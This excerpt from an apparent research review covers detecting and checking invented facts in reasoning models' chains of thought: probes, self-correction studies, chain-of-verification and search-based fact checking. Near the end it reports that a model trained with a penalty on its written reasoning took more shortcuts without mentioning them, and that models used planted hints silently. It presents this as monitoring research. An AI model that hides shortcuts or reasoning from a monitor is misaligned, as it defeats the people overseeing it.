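Timing is a bigger practical problem. In the first third of Llama's traces, the sentence probes caught only 31–34% of the false sentences, compared with more than 80% in the last third. Early errors matter most because the model may build on them, as gpt-oss-20b did when it invented support for a wrong date. But the low early figure is partly due to using the same threshold throughout the trace, as the detector's AUROC was higher early on (0.89) than late (0.82). A lower threshold for early sentences would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

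Two studies that mainly use mathematics are less encouraging. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) look for the first wrong step by measuring how abruptly the hidden states change between steps. The practical version of their detector beat others on the kinds of data used in training, but failed on new models and datasets. It also processes the whole trace before identifying an error, so it cannot stop the model when the error occurs.

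Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, restarted Qwen3 models from many points in their failed reasoning traces to see where success became very unlikely. A hidden-state probe for wrong final answers had an AUROC of 0.81, while a classifier that used only text features, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77–0.78. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the traces that a single step had ruined. No single probe located that step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length alone.

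A live monitor may be unable to do part of that task, because whether a wrong step ruins a proof depends on what the model writes next. A false date is false as soon as it appears, so the results do not rule out a good detector for invented facts. They show that a probe can predict wrong answers fairly well without being able to find where the reasoning failed.

### Moving a probe to new models and subjects

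How well a probe works outside the setting it was trained in varies widely. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe trained on one model to check text written by another, AUROC was typically only 0.02–0.04 lower than on text from the probe's own model. Probes trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Many laboratory tests use short questions, so their results may overstate how well a probe would work on a long reasoning trace.

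*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject area did not work on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for Llama 3.3 70B reached AUROCs above 0.95 on the same kind of data they were trained on. On other kinds of falsehood, some did well and others failed. One probe scored about 0.28, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rate true statements as less truthful than false ones. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each.

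Much of the disagreement may come from how broadly the detectors were trained, since Obeso and colleagues used thousands of prompts on many subjects. Broader training would not help if teaching a model to reason removed the signal itself. Yao and colleagues reported a partial loss of this kind, though their figures are doubtful.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate probe raises many false alarms when most claims are true. Suppose a trace contains 20 claims, 2 of them false, and a probe catches 80% of false claims but also flags 10% of true ones. On average, it flags 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 false claims and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 true ones, so only 47% of its flags are correct. The assumed 80% is slightly optimistic, because the best of Obeso and colleagues' probes caught 72% of the invented items in Llama 3.3 70B's long factual answers at the same 10% false-alarm rate.

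The value of a flag depends heavily on how many claims are false to begin with:

| False claims out of 20 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 47% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 73% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 89% |

Making the model abstain whenever the probe flags a claim would be a mistake, since it would reject most long traces just for containing more claims. If the probe wrongly flags 10% of true claims and these false alarms are independent, a trace with 5 claims, all true, has a 41% chance of at least one flag. With 20 true claims, the chance is 88%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more false claims.

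The probe is more useful for deciding what to check. In the example with 2 false claims, a slower method such as a web search would have to check only the 3.4 claims flagged on average, instead of all 20, which would save a lot of time if each check is slow. Of the 16.6 unflagged claims, 0.4 would be false, or about 2%, compared with 10% in the whole trace. However, the false claims that the probe misses may well be those the model is most confident about.

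Yu and colleagues note that a detector's score alone is not enough to decide whether to answer, verify, revise or abstain. Even a low score might justify a search when the question is about a drug dose, while for a quiz question the developer might just add a warning to the answer.

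## Checking the claims in a chain of thought by re-asking and by outside evidence

A detector can flag a claim as risky, but it cannot establish whether the claim is true. The easiest way to check is to have the model reconsider the claim. Reasoning models often do this unprompted, with a phrase such as "wait, let me check". A developer can also ask the model about the claim in a new question, or look for evidence outside the model.

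### What a second look changes

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change an answer when they recheck it. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used a language model to mark every line that stated a possible answer, and treated the text between consecutive answers as a reflection.

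More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17–48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to fix. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% accuracy when allowed to finish thinking, and 80.9% when an automatic detector stopped it after its first answer. Further thinking therefore fixed about a fifth of the wrong first answers, after subtracting any right answers it changed to wrong ones. This is a rough estimate, since the detector may sometimes have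 stopped the model in the wrong place, and it leaves out any checks the model made before its first answer.

Kang and colleagues found that training two small models on examples of successful correction did not help them correct wrong answers. The share of training traces that corrected a wrong answer ranged from none to all, but the chance that a model followed a wrong answer with a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%.

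These results all come from mathematics, where a model can redo a calculation, but it can't check the year of an award that way. When Zhao and colleagues appended "Wait" to the traces of open models on factual questions, accuracy fluctuated without consistently improving.

### Errors in a model's own text and in a user's

A model may leave an error alone because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these cases by placing the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. One of the errors was "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1. If a model corrects the user but not itself, it must have had the knowledge. Tsui calls the shortfall a blind spot:

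blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same error from a user)

On school mathematics, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error came from the user and 65.5% of the time when it was in its own answer, a blind spot of 33%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed most of it. These are the average accuracies:

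| Test | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own answer | Error in its own answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to their training text. The typical training example for ordinary chat models contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical reasoning trace contains 30 of them in one large dataset and 170 in another. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%.

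Reasoning models have therefore mostly learned to recheck their answers, but they may still not find the errors. Tsui also showed two small chat models their own factual errors as if a user had written them. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 4 of its 76 errors and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 14 of 130. Neither is a reasoning model, and the test cannot show how many of the remaining errors the models knew enough to correct. But the large contrast with arithmetic suggests that models often fail to correct factual errors mainly because they lack the knowledge or can't retrieve it, rather than because they are reluctant to question their own text.

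### Asking again without the draft

A model that reviews a claim with its earlier text in view may just repeat it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, designed a procedure to avoid this:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It lists questions that would test the claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions without seeing the draft.
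4. It writes a revised answer in the light of the results.

For instance, a model asked to name politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of its revised list.

The procedure works because models often answer a direct question better than they recall the same fact in passing. Llama 65B, an early open model, answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly, but only about 17% of the names it gave in such lists were correct. Checking raised that share to 36%. It removed about three quarters of the wrong names from the average list, along with a third of the correct ones.

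The researchers compared several versions of the procedure on short biographies, using an automatic fact-checker. Multiplying the number of facts by the share that were supported gives the rough counts in the last two columns:

| Version | Share of facts supported | Facts per biography | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Checking with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
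| Checking with the draft hidden | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, then a separate comparison of draft and check answers | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft helped, but less than the final step, in which the model compared each check answer with the draft and stated whether they agreed. The full procedure removed about half of the unsupported facts but only about one supported fact for every two biographies.

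The wording of the check questions also mattered. On a harder set of list questions, 22% of names were right when the model wrote open questions and 19% when it wrote yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposed, so asking when a bridge opened is better than asking whether it opened in 1931.

The experiments used drafts from a model without reasoning training, so they do not directly show how well the procedure would work on a chain of thought. When a reasoning model writes "let me check", its earlier guesses are still in the trace, so it has the same disadvantage as a model that checks a draft with the draft still in its context. A developer could avoid this by asking about each claim in a new conversation.

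But re-asking cannot add knowledge. The proof by Zhao and colleagues covers any number of questions to a fixed model, in any order, so it applies to check questions as well as to long thinking. Re-asking can recover a fact that the model failed to recall the first time, but a model that has learned a false date will probably repeat it. When Kim and colleagues tested two small models, about a third of the errors remained under every rewording and instruction they tried. On very rare facts, a commercial system with a search tool did better than chain-of-verification.

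### Checking a trace against outside evidence

Outside evidence can supply what the model lacks. As an invented example, suppose someone asks who was president of the United States when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and a model writes this trace:

"The Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco with Marin County. It opened in 1931, and about 40 reporters attended. Herbert Hoover was president then. So the answer is Hoover."

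The check has five steps. A program extracts the factual claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, searches for evidence, gives the claim a label, and then repairs the answer or makes the model abstain. The first four steps might produce this:

| Claim in the trace | Self-contained version | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge links San Francisco with Marin County | The Golden Gate Bridge links San Francisco with Marin County | Maps agree | Supported |
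| It opened in 1931 | The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1931 | It opened in May 1937 | Refuted |
| About 40 reporters attended | About 40 reporters attended the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge | The search finds no count | Unknown |
| Hoover was president then | Herbert Hoover was president of the United States in 1931 | Hoover held office from 1929 to 1933 | Supported |

In the final step, the program must correct the date, then find everything that depended on it and have the model work it out again. The claim about Hoover is true of 1931, but the answer based on it is wrong because Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1937. The model can leave out the claim about the number of reporters, which doesn't affect the answer. If the search had found no opening date, the model should have abstained or warned the user that it was unsure.

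### Where evidence checks go wrong

Each of these steps can fail. Gekhman and colleagues' instructions for extracting facts from traces kept only complete statements that make sense alone, and gave "The year is 2001" as an example of what to leave out. This rule could miss a bare guess at a date, even if the rest of the trace depends on it. A looser rule would include too much. When gpt-oss-20b proposed several years for John Mylopoulos' fellowship and then abstained, a checker that treated every proposal as a claim would have counted several falsehoods, even though the trace misled nobody.

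Rewriting a claim can change whether it is true. "Hoover was president then" could become a true statement about 1931, as in the table, or a false one about the day the bridge opened. Either version can lead to the right repair, but only if the program tracks how the claims depend on each other.

Searches can return evidence about the wrong thing. A question in BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents to search, described the writer of an article about an animated film as the winner of an architecture medal, but the winner was a different person with the same name. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this and nine other faulty entries among 200 questions they examined, so even evidence prepared by people contains such mistakes.

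Their FineVerify method checks a final answer rather than a trace but uses similar steps. A model splits the question into conditions that the right answer must meet, searches for evidence on each one, and labels each condition supported, contradicted or not found. It repeats this for several candidate answers and chooses the one with the largest share of supported conditions.

It is difficult to decide how a checker should treat missing evidence. Gekhman and colleagues' checker counted a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it. Yu and colleagues argue that this is right when an answer must rest on a supplied document. In an open search, they argue, the label should be "unknown", because there may be no evidence online for a true claim. They add that "unknown" should not count in a claim's favour either.

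A checker that rejects answers only when it finds contradicting evidence would miss most wrong answers. In FineVerify's human-reviewed sample, the checkers almost never found such evidence against a wrong answer. GPT-5 mini labelled 3 of 60 conditions as contradicted across five wrong answers, and Gemini 3 Flash labelled 3 of 83. Missing evidence exposed wrong answers far more often. When the researchers counted "not found" as support, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, hardly better than the 49.5% it got from a single attempt without checking.

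A checker can also share the errors of the model it checks. In both studies, the model that judged the evidence was the same as the one that wrote the claims, or closely related to it. The search results limit this problem because the checker can read a date instead of recalling it. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the FineVerify labels for both models.

The 96% agreement figure doesn't show a difference between the two models, since most conditions are easy to label. The most important measure is how often a checker notices that a wrong answer fails a condition. According to the reviewers, GPT-5 mini's five wrong answers failed 35 conditions, and the model missed 1 of these failures. Gemini 3 Flash's five wrong answers failed 20, and the model missed 4. The samples are tiny, but a checker that misses a fifth of the failures is much weaker than 96% agreement suggests, particularly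 when a wrong answer fails only one or two conditions. Most of Gemini's wrong answers were nearly right in this way, with 81% of their conditions labelled as supported.

The last step, repair, may be the least reliable when the model does it alone. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with edited traces, the model accepted most of the corrections but kept its false final answer in more than three quarters of the cases. Correcting the false claim, deleting the text after it, and having the model continue from there would at least remove the conclusions that relied on that claim.

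Checking every claim is also expensive. At the prices listed for the FineVerify tests, GPT-5 mini's output cost $2 per million tokens and a web search cost one cent. A trace of 3,300 tokens would cost about 0.7 cents to write, and one search for each of 20 claims would cost 20 cents, about 30 times as much. This is a good reason for using a cheap probe to select which claims to look up.

### How much checking improves answers

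Gekhman and colleagues estimated what a developer could gain by checking the facts in traces. Using the 100 traces per question from their audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash, they calculated how accurate the model would be if it answered only from certain traces:

| Traces used | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only traces that recall some facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
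| Only traces whose recalled facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The full gain on SimpleQA Verified was 3.4 percentage points, but 2.3 of these came from choosing traces that recalled any facts, which requires no fact-checking. Checking whether the facts were true added the other 1.1 points, and it added 1.4 on EntityQuestions. These gains are simulated and leave out a few questions that had no suitable traces. A real system would have to generate traces until one passed.

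The gain is also small for the effort involved. A developer with a search tool could use it to look up the answer instead of checking the chain of thought, and that helps much more. Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking helped GPT-5 mini on the hard research questions in BrowseComp-Plus only when the model could search. With search, longer thinking raised accuracy by 12 points and cut the error rate on the questions it answered from 29% to 13%. The model answered slightly more of the questions, 61% compared with 58%, so the drop in errors did not come from abstaining more often.

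A longer run can find and compare more documents if the model has a search tool, but otherwise the extra text can come only from the model's weights. The result covers one model, though, and a fixed collection of human-checked documents is easier to search than the open web.

Checking the answers brought further gains. Over four sets of search questions, these were the average accuracies in the FineVerify tests:

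| Method | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Most common of four answers | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| New answer that the model composes from all four | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |

Simpler methods gave most of FineVerify's improvement over a single attempt, and for Gemini 3 Flash, FineVerify did no better than having the model combine its four answers. FineVerify's advantage grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, it raised GPT-5 mini's score from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16, while taking the most common answer hardly helped at any number of attempts. Wrong answers to these questions are plausible and varied, and the right one may come up only once. When at least one of four answers was right, FineVerify chose a right one 91% of the time for GPT-5 mini and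 94% for Gemini.

FineVerify always returns its best candidate, however weak the evidence, so these figures do not show how well it would prevent fabrication. The model could instead abstain when the best candidate fails a condition, but Zhao and colleagues did not report testing this.

Web search still leaves many errors in longer answers. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that it cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to just over 30%. GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search also had a rate of about 30%. A model that finds a relevant page must still report its contents accurately.

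### What a visible trace leaves out

People can check intermediate claims only if they can read them. Yu and colleagues point out that a provider may show users the full trace, a summary or nothing. A summary can help an outsider judge the answer, but the outsider cannot check the steps it omits. Developers can still check the full traces of their own models, so this mainly limits users and independent researchers.

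Even a complete trace doesn't record the computation that produced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, that models often used a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave some right answers after only repeated filler text, so part of recall can happen without being written out.

A clean trace is therefore weak evidence that the final answer is correct. In Gekhman and colleagues' audit, which excluded claims that stated the answer, fewer than half of the clean SimpleQA Verified traces led to a correct answer. A practical system would have to check the final answer too, and if it can check only one claim, it should check that answer.

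Training a model to produce clean traces may make them less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

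The same could happen with false claims. Li and Ng's training method penalizes sentences in the trace that the reference passages contradict. That might teach a model to recall facts more carefully, or only to stop writing down its doubtful guesses while still answering from them. Their results do not show which. Selecting among finished traces carries less of this risk because it does not change the weights, but the risk returns once a developer rewards the model for traces that pass. Yu and colleagues report that training that penalizes length can similarly remove the signs a monitor relies on while barely reducing accuracy.

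### The checks compared

The checks differ most in whether they bring in new information. Two of them use search. The rest depend on the model's own weights, so they can show that a claim is doubtful but cannot supply a fact the model never learned. The human counterparts in the last column are loose comparisons of function and do not imply that the model has a similar mechanism.

| Check | What it can catch | What it needs | When it acts | Closest human step |
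|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over the next token | Hesitation between possible words or dates | Token probabilities | While the model writes | A feeling of rightness, in Gilboa and colleagues' account |
| Probe on hidden states | Claims whose internal signals resemble known fabrications | Hidden states and labelled examples | While the model writes | The early warning in Turner and Coltheart's theory |
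| Semantic entropy | Answers that change between attempts | Several answers | After the answers are complete | Judging one's confidence, in Koriat and Goldsmith's model |
| Comparison of traces (RACE) | Conflicting reasons for the same answer | Several readable traces | After the traces are complete | Checking whether memories fit together |
| Second look within the trace | Mostly slips that the model can work out again | More thinking | During the trace | Moscovitch's check of a memory against other knowledge |
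| Chain-of-verification | False claims that the model gets right when asked directly | Separate questions that hide the draft | Between the draft and the final answer | A new search of memory with a better cue |
| Search for each claim | Claims that evidence refutes or fails to support | Readable claims and a search tool | After a claim, before the user sees the answer | Comparing a memory with the original material, as in Triviño and colleagues' training |
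| FineVerify | Answers that fail a condition in the question | Several candidate answers and a search tool | After each candidate answer | Checking whether a memory answers the question |
| Abstention threshold | Answers with low confidence, including some correct ones | A reliable score from another check | Just before the final answer | The criterion in Koriat and Goldsmith's model |
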